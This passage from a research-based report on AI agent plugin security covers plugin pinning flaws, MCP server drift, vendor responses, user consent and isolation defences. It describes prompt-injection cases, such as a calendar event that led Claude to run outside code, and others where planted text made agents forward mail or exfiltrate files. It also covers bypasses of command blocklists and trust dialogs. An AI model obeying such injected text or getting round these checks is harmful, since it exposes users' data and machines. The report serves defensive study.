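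A marketplace could accept only plugins hosted on GitHub, but AIR objects that this would exclude hosting services the agents officially support, and that it would not stop the Gemini CLI variant. The reliable repair has to be in the agent, and the four vendors responded differently:

| Agent | Vendor's response | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic confirmed its fix to AIR on June 17 | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
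| Codex | OpenAI added the check, and AIR verified it on August 12 | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | GitHub said that its site blocks such branch names; AIR reported no response about the agent itself | No fix reported as of October 6 |
| Gemini CLI | Google confirmed on August 4 that it would not patch a product it was retiring | No fix planned; Google has moved consumer users to Antigravity CLI |

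Copilot's status is the most likely to have changed since. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), the source of the October date, compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on September 27 and found no Copilot release that added the check.

GitHub's answer is correct for plugins on its own site. But according to its documentation, Copilot's command-line tool can install a plugin from any Git address, so the answer does not cover every plugin that Copilot accepts. GitHub also describes pinned installs in the documentation as "immune to force-pushes or tag/branch moves", which is the guarantee that Plugin4Shell broke. Commit pinning was a new feature, which GitHub lists among the additions in pre-release 1.0.70-0 of the tool.

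Anthropic fixed the flaw quickly but barely announced it. Digital Matters read the nine release notes for version 2.1.179 and found items about connection drops, scrolling and plugin loading speed, but nothing about pins. OpenAI's changelog does have a short entry about verifying plugin checkouts. The flaw had no CVE number when The Hacker News checked on September 18, and none of the four vendors had published an advisory. A company that relies on CVEs and vendor advisories to track vulnerabilities could easily have missed it.

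### Silent drift among MCP servers

These cases show how a plugin can change, but not how often it happens. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often MCP servers change. Kraishan, a researcher at Texas Tech University, copied the entire public MCP registry in August 2026, when it listed 21,643 servers and 72,606 versions, the oldest from September 2025.

Kraishan compared consecutive versions of the 8,900 servers that had more than one, 37,160 pairs in all. The comparison covered the three things the registry records: a server's description, the software packages to install, and the web addresses of any remote endpoints. Kraishan calls a change silent if the identifiers stay the same but the meaning or destination changes.

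| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to description, packages or addresses | 4,547 | 51.1% |
| At least one silent change | About 3,600 | 40.6% |
| A rewritten description | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| A remote address that moved to a different host | 370 | 4.2% |

The 40.6% figure is less alarming than it sounds because the study counts every rewritten description, whether the developer fixed a typo or gave the server a new purpose. About nine in ten of the servers with silent drift had a rewritten description. The figure also misses some of the most important changes. The registry does not store tool descriptions, so a developer could add a malicious instruction to one without leaving a trace in the registry's data.

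The 370 servers that moved to a different host matter more for security. A user who had approved one of them could send data to another machine under the same server name, and the protocol has no way to notify hosts that already use the server. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine migrations and does not claim that any was malicious, but a migration and a takeover look the same in the registry. The share barely changed when Kraishan limited the influence of servers with very many versions, one of which had published 1,159.

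Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. Kraishan concludes that a review at installation typically describes a server that has already changed that day. This overstates the problem, because the median excludes the nearly half of servers that never changed, and changes on launch day don't affect someone who installs the server months later. Early changes are still a practical problem for a marketplace that reviews new entries as they arrive.

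Kraishan also ran a pattern-based scanner on the source code of 14,353 servers, of which 6,699 had more than one version. The odds of a high-severity finding were about three times as high for servers with silent drift as for the others. Kraishan suspects that both come from careless development. Project size could also explain the link, because larger projects give a scanner more code to flag and may change more often. The comparison does not adjust for size. Kraishan checked 294 of the findings by hand and confirmed only 56% of them.

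The scanner found no openly malicious tool descriptions in any of the 14,353 servers. It would have missed disguised ones, but the result is consistent with most drift being ordinary development. Drift is therefore poor evidence of an attack, though a reviewer with limited time could reasonably use it to decide which servers to examine first.

Kraishan recommends that the registry keep a history of tool definitions, publish the differences between versions in a form hosts can read, and require fresh consent when a server moves to another host. In the meantime, a host could record the remote address and a fingerprint of the installed package when a user first connects, and warn the user if either changes. This method, called trust on first use, would have flagged the postmark-mcp update and would flag moves like the 370. It assumes the first version was safe, and it cannot detect new code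 behind an unchanged remote address.

### Pinning and security updates

Pinning a plugin to one version blocks every change, including fixes. Anthropic fixed two serious flaws in its Git server in December 2025, and anyone who had pinned an earlier version kept both flaws until they changed the pin. The choice between pinning and automatic updates depends on whether the next update is more likely to contain an attack or a fix that the user urgently needs. Neither Kraishan's census nor the study of ClawHub by Li and colleagues measured how often updates contain each.

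The ClawHub study suggests that a person who pins a typical skill misses few security fixes, since skill developers rarely replaced vulnerable packages. Pinning an MCP server is probably riskier, because a single mistake in handling input can expose a whole machine, and maintainers have fixed several such mistakes. A late fix is most dangerous for a server that anyone on the internet can call.

Pinning a plugin also does not pin everything it installs. Nearly all skills with dependencies leave at least one without a fixed version. A user who wants a thorough pin therefore has to pin the dependencies too, and then watch for fixes to those packages as well as to the plugin.

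Hosts can update some plugins automatically and leave other updates to the user. In Copilot's command-line tool, plugins from the built-in marketplace update at the start of a session in a trusted folder, but GitHub leaves automatic updates off for marketplaces that users add themselves. Users can turn them on, but settings in someone else's repository can't do it for them. The tool also shows when a newer version is available and lets the user decide whether to install it. Users still need some basis for that decision, and a notice that postmark-mcp 1.0.16 was available would not have given them one.

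The most useful way to review an update is to read a list of the differences between the pinned version and the new one. In postmark-mcp, the important difference was one line, which is far easier to judge than a whole package. An organisation can have one person read the changes, starting with security fixes, and then move the pin for everyone. This may be too much work for someone working alone with 20 plugins, and removing the ones they rarely use would probably help more.

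Waiting a week or two before accepting an update takes less effort, but it works only if somebody else finds the problem in that time, which is far from certain. AIR did not report the TrojanPony campaign until November 2026, although the first copies had appeared on GitHub in July.

The case for pinning is much weaker for the host itself. Its maker is usually a known company, and the checks that protect users from plugins are in the host's own code. Claude Code normally updates itself, so most users received the Plugin4Shell fix without knowing about it. Anyone who had pinned an older version because it worked well kept the flaw, and the release notes gave them no reason to update.

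## Why plugin security is neglected

Some of the worst weaknesses in AI plugins are easy to fix. About one line of code would have stopped Plugin4Shell, and most authors of ClawHub skills with outdated packages could have used a fixed version from the start. Such weaknesses often remain because the people who could fix them have little reason to, and the people who would benefit can't fix them themselves.

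One explanation is that hosts gain from offering many plugins quickly, plugin developers are often individuals without security staff, users can't see what they accept when they install a plugin, and everyone involved can assume that someone else has checked it. If all of this is true, a dangerous plugin can go unexamined without anyone being reckless. Some of these claims are better supported than others.

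### Hosts gain from many plugins

Each plugin adds a feature that the host's maker did not have to build. Reviewing plugins costs money and slows the catalogue's growth, while the harm from a bad plugin falls mostly on its users. Makers of competing hosts therefore have a reason to open their catalogues first and add checks later.

Antanavicius, a maintainer of the official MCP Registry, told Socket, a company that sells code scanning, that the registry team was "starting off by delegating source-code level concerns to package registries". The team postponed code scanning and measures against tool poisoning until after the first working version.

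Growth has also made thorough review harder. Hereiz and colleagues counted changes to Claude Code plugins in repositories with at least ten GitHub stars. They found 2,923 in October 2025, when Anthropic launched the plugin system, and 25,618 in March 2026. Reviewing every change would have required almost nine times as much capacity in March as in October.

Commercial gain can't be the whole explanation, though. OpenClaw's maintainers call the project "a labor of love" and have no budget to pay people who report flaws. The MCP Registry is also a community project, with few people to moderate it. Both have the same reasons as a company to want many plugins, but they may also lack the means to check them.

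Hosts may also gain less from having many plugins than they expect. Zhu and colleagues, cited by Hereiz and colleagues, compared 20,000 skills and found that 75% closely matched at least one other. A marketplace could reject many of these near-copies and lose few features.

### Who writes and maintains plugins

On April 2, 2026, Hereiz and colleagues searched GitHub for Claude Code marketplaces and found 10,646 repositories, nearly half of which had no stars. The researchers kept the 1,926 with at least ten stars and examined 77,773 commits that changed a plugin's components.

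These commits came from 3,948 authors, or about two per repository. About 72% of the marketplaces offered a single plugin, which the researchers attribute to people publishing tools for themselves or their team. These figures are consistent with authors working alone or in small groups. But the study did not record who employed the authors or whether they had help with security, so it supports that part of the explanation only indirectly.

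New features made up 39.6% of plugin commits, compared with 17.2% in an earlier study of 116 conventional open-source projects. Fixes were about as common in both, at roughly a quarter of commits. Tests accounted for only 0.5% of plugin commits. The conventional projects were much older, which probably explains some of the difference in feature work, since new projects have more features to add.

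The developers had not simply abandoned their work. Only 6% of the repositories had no commits after the first, and 21% of all commits were routine upkeep, although almost two thirds of a sample of these only raised a version number. The study excluded less popular repositories, which may well get less attention.

Plugins also need maintenance that ordinary testing tools don't cover. When an author changes a script, the instructions in SKILL.md may have to change too, or the agent will run the script incorrectly. Hereiz and colleagues read 64 sets of changes that edited both, and in 50 of them the script change had made the instruction change necessary. One author who replaced the name of a model had to update 24 SKILL.md files, and no compiler would have warned them if they had missed one.

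Companies with security staff make basic mistakes too. Koi found command injection, the same flaw as in the travel skill, in three extensions that Anthropic had written and promoted. The extensions connected Claude to Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes, and had more than 350,000 downloads.

### How maintainers respond to vulnerability reports

*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about maintainers. The researchers traced what happened to 53 vulnerabilities affecting 45 MCP servers. They took 35 from the US National Vulnerability Database and 18 from the GitHub issue pages of well-known servers.

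| Maintainer's response | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed as a high priority | 33 | 62.3% |
| Fixed as a low priority | 8 | 15.1% |
| Replied but did not fix | 9 | 17.0% |
| Did not respond | 3 | 5.7% |

Fixes arrived an average of 37.3 days after the first public report, so attackers could have read about a typical flaw for more than a month before users had a fix. The unfixed flaws had been public for an average of 92.3 days when the researchers stopped collecting data.

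Most of these maintainers took the reports seriously, and their delays seem due more to a lack of time or expertise than to indifference. The average repair changed about 204 lines of code across three or four files. Four of the 41 repairs left the flaw exploitable, so only 37 of the 53 vulnerabilities (70%) had a working fix.

A security fix can be incomplete. Attackers could make Markdownify, a server that converts web pages to a simple text format, fetch pages from a private network. A contributor added a check for private addresses, but a user then pointed out that the check had the same weaknesses as the outside code it was based on.

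These maintainers did much better than the skill authors on ClawHub, who rarely replaced vulnerable packages. However, someone had reported each of the 53 flaws, while many of the skill authors may not have known about theirs. The MCP sample also favours popular servers and flaws serious enough for a public record, so response times for obscure servers could be much longer.

Hosts can sometimes block attacks on a vulnerable server before its author fixes it. Shi and colleagues added security warnings to the servers' tool descriptions and had the model reconsider each call before making it. With GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the attack success rate fell from 56.6% to 0.04%. A warning about the wrong vulnerability worked almost as well, so much of the benefit may come from making the model more cautious. The method doesn't fix the server's code, so an attacker who can call the server directly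 can still exploit it.

### What users can see

Users rarely see the full tool descriptions that hosts give to the model, and those descriptions contain little about safety. Shi and colleagues collected the descriptions of 1,856 tools from 100 MCP servers. About 65% gave only the tool's basic function, and 7% mentioned a security restriction or possible misuse.

Updates are also hard to judge because a plugin's "documentation" is often the text that the agent follows. Developers often label each commit by type, and someone checking an update might reasonably skip those labelled as documentation. Hereiz and colleagues examined 8,007 commits with this label, which came either from the developer or from the researchers' first round of sorting. Only 16% changed documentation meant for people, and most of the rest added or corrected instructions for the agent.

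When users can't tell a secure plugin from an insecure one, authors gain little by working on security. A plugin whose author spent a week on security looks no safer in the catalogue than one whose author spent the week adding features. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the American slang for a bad used car.

### Checks that each party leaves to another

The MCP Registry confirms that a server's publisher controls the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name, but Model Context Protocol leaves security scanning to package registries such as npm and to marketplaces that reuse the MCP Registry's data. Scanning is optional for those marketplaces, and Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* mentions it only as an example of something they might add. The MCP Registry's moderation policy warns users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation".

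For example, a skill on ClawHub helped users find MCP servers in a registry and produced the commands to install them. In its audit, ClawHub noted that the registry's data did not describe or verify what the servers' tools would do when they ran. The audit did not include running the skill, and ClawHub advised users to verify the servers' publishers, permissions and behaviour themselves. This left the final check to users, who usually have the least time and expertise for it.

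Other policies divide the work in similar ways:

| Policy | What the organisation takes on | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* | Flaws in the protocol and its official development kits | Isolating a local server, which is up to whoever runs it |
| OpenClaw's installation rules | A warning before an installation from a new outside source | Deciding whether to trust the plugin |
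| OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* | Confirmation prompts that plugins can use | Requesting only necessary permissions and preparing for prompt injection, which are up to the developer |

OpenClaw treats ClawHub as a trusted source, so users who install from it don't see the warning about unfamiliar sources. They do see a separate prompt if ClawHub has rated a release suspicious. OpenClaw has no built-in step that blocks dangerous code during installation, so ClawHub's rating matters more than users might realise.

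These organisations are all open about their policies, and each division of work is defensible on its own. For example, npm is better placed than the MCP Registry to scan npm packages. But few users will read all the policies and work out which checks nobody has done.

### A calendar event and a declined report

These divisions of responsibility lead to disputes when a researcher reports a problem and the vendor replies that the user had agreed to the risk. One example is *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, published on February 9, 2026 by LayerX, which sells browser security. The extensions are local MCP servers that users of Claude's desktop application can install with one click.

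LayerX tested Claude with two plugins, one that read a Google calendar and another, Desktop Commander, that could run commands on the computer. The researchers put instructions in a calendar event, then asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it". Claude followed the instructions in the event and ran outside code. LayerX rated the flaw 10, the maximum severity, and called this way of connecting plugins "fundamentally unsafe and easily exploitable".

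Anthropic declined to fix the flaw, saying it "falls outside our current threat model" because users "explicitly configure and grant permissions to MCP servers". A spokesperson added, in Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, that the victim must also have "granted permission to run them without prompts". In response, Roy Paz of LayerX called for a "shared responsibility" model that would clarify who must secure each layer.

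LayerX emphasises that the attack needed no confirmation, but if the user had earlier chosen to turn confirmations off, the attack is less alarming than LayerX's own severity rating of 10 suggests.

The user agreed to a calendar reader and to a tool that runs commands, but not necessarily to letting anyone who could put an event in their calendar choose the commands. Neither plugin's author could have fixed the problem alone, because a calendar plugin has to return the text of events and Desktop Commander has to run commands. Only the host handles both, so it is the natural place for a safeguard. It could, for instance, ask for confirmation whenever text from outside leads to a command, even if the user has turned off other prompts.

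OpenClaw's decisions in March 2026 show a more precise version of the vendor's argument. OSV's March 3 record of OpenClaw's clarification about plugins that run commands, *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026), lists "Install only trusted plugins" as the first remedy. Ten days later, GitLab's *GHSA-99qw-6mr3-36qr* (2026) recorded a case that OpenClaw did treat as a vulnerability and fix. OpenClaw had been loading any plugin it found in the current project folder, so a user who downloaded a malicious project and started OpenClaw there would run the plugin without having installed it.

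The user had decided to trust the plugin in only one of these cases, so OpenClaw's distinction is consistent. But advising users to install only trusted plugins doesn't help them find out which ones deserve trust.

A vendor's refusal to change its software can also create work for many developers. In April 2026, the security firm OX Security reported that MCP's development kits could pass outside input directly into a command when they started a local program. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and declined to change the protocol. Each developer who lets outside input reach that step therefore has to add a check, and some will probably forget.

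### OWASP's changing categories

Security professionals have also changed how they describe the problem. In 2023 OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, listed "insecure plugin design" among the ten main risks for language-model applications. TechTarget's *ChatGPT plugin flaws introduce enterprise security risks* applied the category to the original ChatGPT plugins and warned that outside plugins might get less scrutiny than a product's own.

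That category suits a plugin whose author made a mistake, such as a weak login. It is a poor fit for the LayerX case, where both plugins worked as designed, or for a legitimate plugin that a criminal later takes over.

OWASP now has a separate list for agents, which Forkast calls the Agentic Top 10 for 2026. ClawHub uses the list's categories to label problems in skills. For example, the audit of the skill that installed MCP servers had one finding under "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities" and another under "Identity and Privilege Abuse". These categories can cover a plugin that has no flaw of its own. They also make it harder to treat security as the plugin author's job alone, since a marketplace controls part of the supply chain and a host controls many of the privileges. But the list doesn't oblige authors, marketplaces or hosts to act.

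### Browser extensions and phone apps

Browser and phone makers faced a similar problem years earlier. They also wanted many outside developers, and most users couldn't judge the code. Apple and Google responded by reviewing apps before listing them and limiting what an app can do after installation. A phone keeps each app's private files separate from those of other apps and blocks access to the camera or location until the user agrees. Chrome runs extensions in a sandbox, without direct access to the rest of the computer.

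Limits on what an app can access matter at least as much as review, because they still apply when a reviewer makes a mistake. A malicious phone game that passes review can't normally read the user's banking app. Installing a Claude Desktop Extension looks much like installing a browser extension, but LayerX points out that Claude's extensions run without a sandbox.

Malicious apps and extensions have repeatedly passed review in older stores, and some extensions turned harmful after a sale or an update. Permissions control whether an app can get certain data, but not what the developer does with it afterwards. Many users accept permission requests without much thought, especially when the app won't work otherwise.

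An AI assistant can weaken the protections that browsers already have. In a separate report, LayerX described how a Chrome extension with no permissions could direct Claude's browser assistant to read the user's email or send messages. The assistant became a confused deputy, giving the extension access that Chrome had correctly refused it. AI hosts would therefore need both browser-style permission screens and control over which plugins can influence the model when it uses another plugin's access.

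Strict limits would also be harder to apply to agents than to most phone apps. A photo editor can work with a few chosen pictures, but a coding agent may need to read a whole project, install packages and run programs it has just written.

### The case for open catalogues

An open catalogue lets people publish a useful tool the day they write it. Many plugins serve a small group, such as the users of one laboratory instrument or an unusual accounting system, and no large company would build them. If the review process were strict, reviewers might never get to these plugins. Review can also delay security fixes as well as new features, unless reviewers give fixes priority.

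Central review gives power to whoever runs it. A company that owns both a host and a marketplace could reject plugins that compete with its own products, or approve its partners' plugins faster. Even fair rules can favour established firms, because a large company can pay for an audit or complete a long form more easily than a solo developer can. The near-copies on skill marketplaces are a reason for better filtering, but they don't justify giving one company control over who may publish.

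These are good arguments against making everyone wait for approval from a single reviewer. They are much weaker against limits that the host enforces automatically, because those limits put little burden on small authors and apply equally to large companies' plugins.

Some hosts and marketplaces have added controls while keeping their catalogues open. Docker, which makes widely used container software, now ties each MCP server it builds for its catalogue to a specific commit. It also uses AI agents to review incoming changes and labels servers as official or community contributions. OpenClaw lets an installation's administrator supply a program that allows, flags or blocks each new plugin or skill, including those from ClawHub.

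Such controls show that even a project without much money need not neglect plugin security. But OpenClaw's check does nothing until someone writes a policy for it, and an organisation with security staff is much more likely to write one than a person who installed an assistant to manage their calendar.

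## Consent, permissions and isolation

Suppose an office worker's AI assistant has two plugins from reputable publishers. The calendar plugin reads events, and the mail plugin can search, read and send email. A stranger sends a meeting invitation whose notes field contains an instruction for the assistant to forward this week's messages about a contract to an outside address. The next morning the worker asks the assistant what is on the calendar.

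Vetting the plugins wouldn't have helped, since both work as advertised. The host needs a way to limit what a plugin can do after installation. It can prompt the user for consent, refuse any action outside a granted list of permissions, or isolate plugins so that hostile text or code in one can't directly reach another.

| Method | What it would stop | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Actions that the user recognises as unwanted | The question comes before the action, shows what matters, and gets the user's attention |
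| Enforced permissions | Actions outside the granted list, even if the model has been fooled | The list is narrow, and every action passes through the check |
| Isolation | The spread of an attack from one plugin to others or to the host | The separation holds, and something checks the messages that cross it |

### One approval that lasts indefinitely

Users usually approve a skill only once, by answering a single question when they install it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the weakness of that approval as one of seven threat categories, which together contain nineteen scenarios. The scenarios cover how a bad skill reaches users and gains authority, what it can do once active, and how the damage can outlast the session or spread to other agents. An earlier version evidently had seventeen scenarios, the number Rashidi (2026) gives in *The Balkanization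 of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July survey of 39 papers.

The researchers define the consent gap as the difference between A, the set of everything the agent can do on the machine, and D, the smaller set of actions that the skill declares. The user agrees to D, plus whatever they noticed in the files, but the skill can direct the agent to do anything in A. For a skill that converts pictures to GIFs, D would be little more than reading and writing image files. In December 2025, researchers at the security firm Cato built such a skill and had its script download ransomware and encrypt the user's files, while the agent received normal output.

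The approval also doesn't expire, and it carries over to changed versions because it is tied to the skill's identity instead of its contents. Tying it to a hash, as pinning does, would prevent the carry-over but require a new approval for every update. Li and colleagues suggest asking again only when a change passes some threshold. That threshold would have to be based on behaviour instead of size, since the harmful update to postmark-mcp added a single line.

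The researchers classify nine of the nineteen scenarios as risks that developers could reduce without changing the skill format, eight as requiring a change to the format, including all three that involve consent, and two as unsolved. This is partly a worst case, because the format leaves a lot to the host. A host that asks before each command gives the user another chance to stop the GIF converter, provided the user reads the question.

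### How carefully people approve actions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests they do object when they have something meaningful to read.

In a controlled test, a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, in each session, replaced one permission prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these numbers to promote an alternative to prompts. The testers also had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects. People may refuse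 more often on their own machines, but the drop during a session is hard to dismiss.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 64% of 203 developers said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The most common kind, at 36%, was access to the internet, outside APIs or connected tools, which would include a call to the mail plugin. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey relied on volunteers, who may not be typical.

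The prompts are partly to blame. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents misusing files, and the user's review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. A prompt from the mail plugin that gave only a tool name and a message number would be just as opaque. The office worker would be much more likely to notice the problem if the prompt named the contract and the outside address.

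Even a clear consent prompt doesn't protect users if it comes too late. Rashidi describes a flaw in Claude Code, since fixed, that allowed a project's code to run before the user had answered the dialog about trusting the folder.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, which asks users for permission less often, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. In this mode, a classifier checks each tool call and blocks those it classifies as risky. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against its latest models in auto mode. However, the average success rate was just 0.09% with the permission checks off, so the models provided most of the protection in that test.

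Auto mode may well be safer than a tired user, but it replaces the user's consent with a guess about what the user wants. Like ordinary permission rules, it also doesn't cover code that a plugin runs by itself.

### Permissions that software enforces

A declared permission limits a plugin only if some program blocks everything the permission doesn't cover. The skill format's existing field for tools removes confirmation prompts but doesn't block any tools. Li and colleagues add that Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, ignores the field.

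Enforcing a permission requires a checkpoint between the model and the tool. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), the model proposes a call, and the system forwards it only if a capability (a grant for that kind of action) authorises it. For the office worker's question, a host could grant only calendar reading. Even if the invitation led the model to propose forwarding mail, the system would block the call.

Permissions are more useful when they end with the task. If the worker had asked the assistant to send an email earlier that morning, the permission to send might still be active when the model reads the invitation. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a system that issues temporary permissions and withdraws each one as soon as its part of the task ends. AgentBound, another system in the survey, applies Android-style permissions to MCP servers and derives them automatically from the servers' source code, so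 the developer doesn't have to list them. However, a list derived from malicious code could include the permissions that code needs.

The measured benefit varies widely:

| System | Attacks that succeeded before | Attacks that succeeded after |
|---|---|---|
| SkillGuard, obvious malicious instructions in skills | 36.7% | 18.0% |
| SkillGuard, instructions whose harm depends on context | 35.3% | 20.7% |
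| Open Agent Passport, with a strict policy | 74.6% | 0% |

*SkillGuard* (2026) enforces permissions on skills, but about half of the attacks that worked before still succeeded. The Open Agent Passport result, which Rashidi cites, looks far better, but it depends on a strict policy and an attacker who can't tamper with the checkpoint. The two systems faced different attacks, so the table doesn't show which is better designed.

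Good policies are hard to write, and a list of forbidden commands is especially weak because a program can usually do the same thing in another way. Rashidi reports that an automated tool, ShellSieve, tested 1,709 such lists from GitHub and found 69.0% to 98.6% of them fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

Lists of permitted commands fail differently, because users make them too broad. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a Claude Code rule that let some shell commands run without asking them. It found that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. Claude Code's auto mode ignores these very broad rules while it is on.

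Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found the same permission acceptable or unacceptable depending on its scope, the task and the environment. A fixed permission to send mail covers emails the worker asks for, but it also allows alarming ones, such as those triggered by instructions in an invitation.

### How IsolateGPT keeps plugins apart

Shadowing works because most assistants put every plugin's text in one context window. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a benchmark of 847 scenarios with older models, attacks that spread from one server to another succeeded 61.3% of the time with MCP and 19.7% with tools connected in other ways. It attributes the difference to the lack of isolation between MCP servers and the trust that passes between them.

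Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024), in *IsolateGPT*, tried to remove the shared context. Three of the five researchers had earlier written the framework for attacks on ChatGPT plugins. Their design has a central hub and a separate compartment, or spoke, for each plugin. The office worker's question would go through it like this:

1. The hub receives the question, and its planner, a language model, decides that only the calendar plugin is needed.
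2. The hub starts the calendar plugin's spoke as a separate process with its own model and memory. It passes along the question and, with the user's permission, any personal data that the plugin needs.
3. The spoke's model reads the invitation and may follow its instructions. It has no mail tool, though, and can't contact the mail plugin, so it has to ask the hub for help with sending mail.
4. The hub compares this request with the plan it made before any model read the invitation. The plan didn't include mail, so the hub shows the user a permission dialog with a warning.
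5. If the user agrees anyway, the hub passes the request to the mail plugin's spoke in a fixed format. IsolateGPT then asks again before the message goes out, because sending mail can't be undone.

The parts of the hub and spokes that carry messages are ordinary programs, so a prompt injection can't make them skip a step. The spokes also run under operating-system limits on files, memory and network addresses.

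Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks on IsolateGPT and on a similar system without isolation, both using GPT-4. Without isolation, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded. With isolation, 7.6% reached a permission dialog, always with a warning. The researchers assumed that users would refuse after a warning, which looks optimistic next to the 13.6% refusal rate in Anthropic's study, although a rare warning may get more attention than one of many routine prompts. Even if users had approved every request, no more than 7.6% of the attacks could have succeeded.

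One of their demonstrations closely resembles the calendar example. A malicious email contained instructions for the assistant to send confidential files from the user's Google Drive to the attacker and then delete the evidence. The attack worked in the system without isolation, but in IsolateGPT the mail plugin couldn't get the files unless the user agreed to the exchange.

IsolateGPT isn't designed to prevent attacks inside a single plugin. The invitation could still make the calendar plugin's model give the worker a false summary of the day or, if the plugin could edit events, delete tomorrow's meetings.

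### The cost of isolation

Every extra model and planning step takes time. Wu and colleagues compared the two systems on 103 requests, with the permission dialogs answered automatically:

| Type of request | Average time without isolation | Average time with IsolateGPT | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plugin | 19.5 seconds | 21.4 seconds | 10% |
| One plugin | 32.0 seconds | 39.2 seconds | 22% |
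| Several plugins | 30.3 seconds | 65.3 seconds | 116% |
| Several plugins that exchange data | 24.7 seconds | 49.3 seconds | 99% |

IsolateGPT added less than 30% to the time taken by three quarters of the requests, a result the researchers emphasise. However, 62 of the 103 requests used one plugin or none, where isolation has little to protect. Requests that combined plugins took about twice as long with isolation. In a sample of the requests, IsolateGPT also cost 1.85 times as much to run. Some of the delay came from starting every spoke afresh, which a finished product could avoid.

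IsolateGPT gave correct final answers as often as the comparison system, with 100% for one or several plugins and 95% when plugins had to exchange data. A later test was much less favourable. *AgentSys* (2026) compared several defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks, using the small model GPT-4o-mini:

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
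|---|---|---|---|
| IsolateGPT | 0% | 6.25% | 6.39% |
| AgentSys | 0.78% | 64.36% | 52.87% |

AgentSys separates subtasks within the agent's memory. The main agent works from a short memory that leaves out the reasoning behind each subtask, so hostile text has fewer chances to influence its later decisions. AgentSys completed slightly more tasks than an agent with no defence, possibly because the shorter memory helped the model keep to the user's request.

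*AGENTSYS* attributes IsolateGPT's low score partly to its rigid order of steps. The weaker model may also have struggled with the planning, and the original tests were simpler, including one in which plugins typed letters of the alphabet. The low score also makes the 0% attack rate less impressive, because a system that rarely finishes a task gives an attack few chances to succeed. The people who ran this comparison also designed the winning system, so an independent test would be useful.

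There is no good evidence yet on whether a host should prioritize isolation or permissions. Rashidi found that none of the surveyed papers had compared the two on the same benchmark.

### Sandboxes, tokens and company rules

Current hosts offer simpler versions of these protections, such as operating-system sandboxes that limit which files and network addresses a program can reach. Li and colleagues note that the same skill runs in a sandbox when a developer uses it through Anthropic's API, but can run with the user's full privileges in Claude Code, where the sandbox is optional.

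A sandbox can also reduce the number of prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) explains that Codex runs actions inside the sandbox automatically and prompts the user only when an action would reach outside it. However, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the company's own sandbox as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability.

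A sandbox would do little about the invitation, because the mail plugin needs to reach the mail service, and forwarding a contract uses the same connection as sending a birthday greeting. A sandbox would help much more if the plugin itself were malicious, because it could block the plugin's access to the worker's files and saved passwords, which a local plugin would otherwise have as ambient authority.

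A narrow token works better here because the mail service itself enforces the token's limits. If the worker uses the assistant only to search and summarise mail, and the service offers a read-only token, the worker can give the mail plugin that token and it won't be able to forward anything. The worker then has to send messages by hand, which is a minor inconvenience for some people but defeats the purpose of the plugin for others.

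Ordinary tokens can't show whether a remote server still runs the software that the user approved. *ACLE-MCP* (2026) adds short-lived permissions and checks fresh evidence about the server's software at each call. In a local simulation, it blocked all six types of misuse tested, while a standard OAuth login blocked none, and both let every legitimate task through. The 95th-percentile response time rose from 12.20 to 15.34 milliseconds. The increase is negligible compared with the seconds a model takes to answer, although real networks and servers could add more delay.

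Organisations can also set rules that staff can't override. An allowlist of approved plugins would keep out an unknown calendar tool, but both plugins in the example would probably be on it. Rules about actions are more useful. Anthropic lets administrators add "hard deny" rules to auto mode for actions it must never approve, even if a user asks. A company could write one that forbids sending confidential mail outside the company, though a classifier still has to recognise each case.

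The company could set a firmer limit with a hook that runs before a tool call. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, explain that such a hook can block the call whatever the model decides. A few lines of code could reject any message to an address outside the company. Staff who write to customers all day would need exceptions, which an attacker could exploit.

### When the harmful act is permitted

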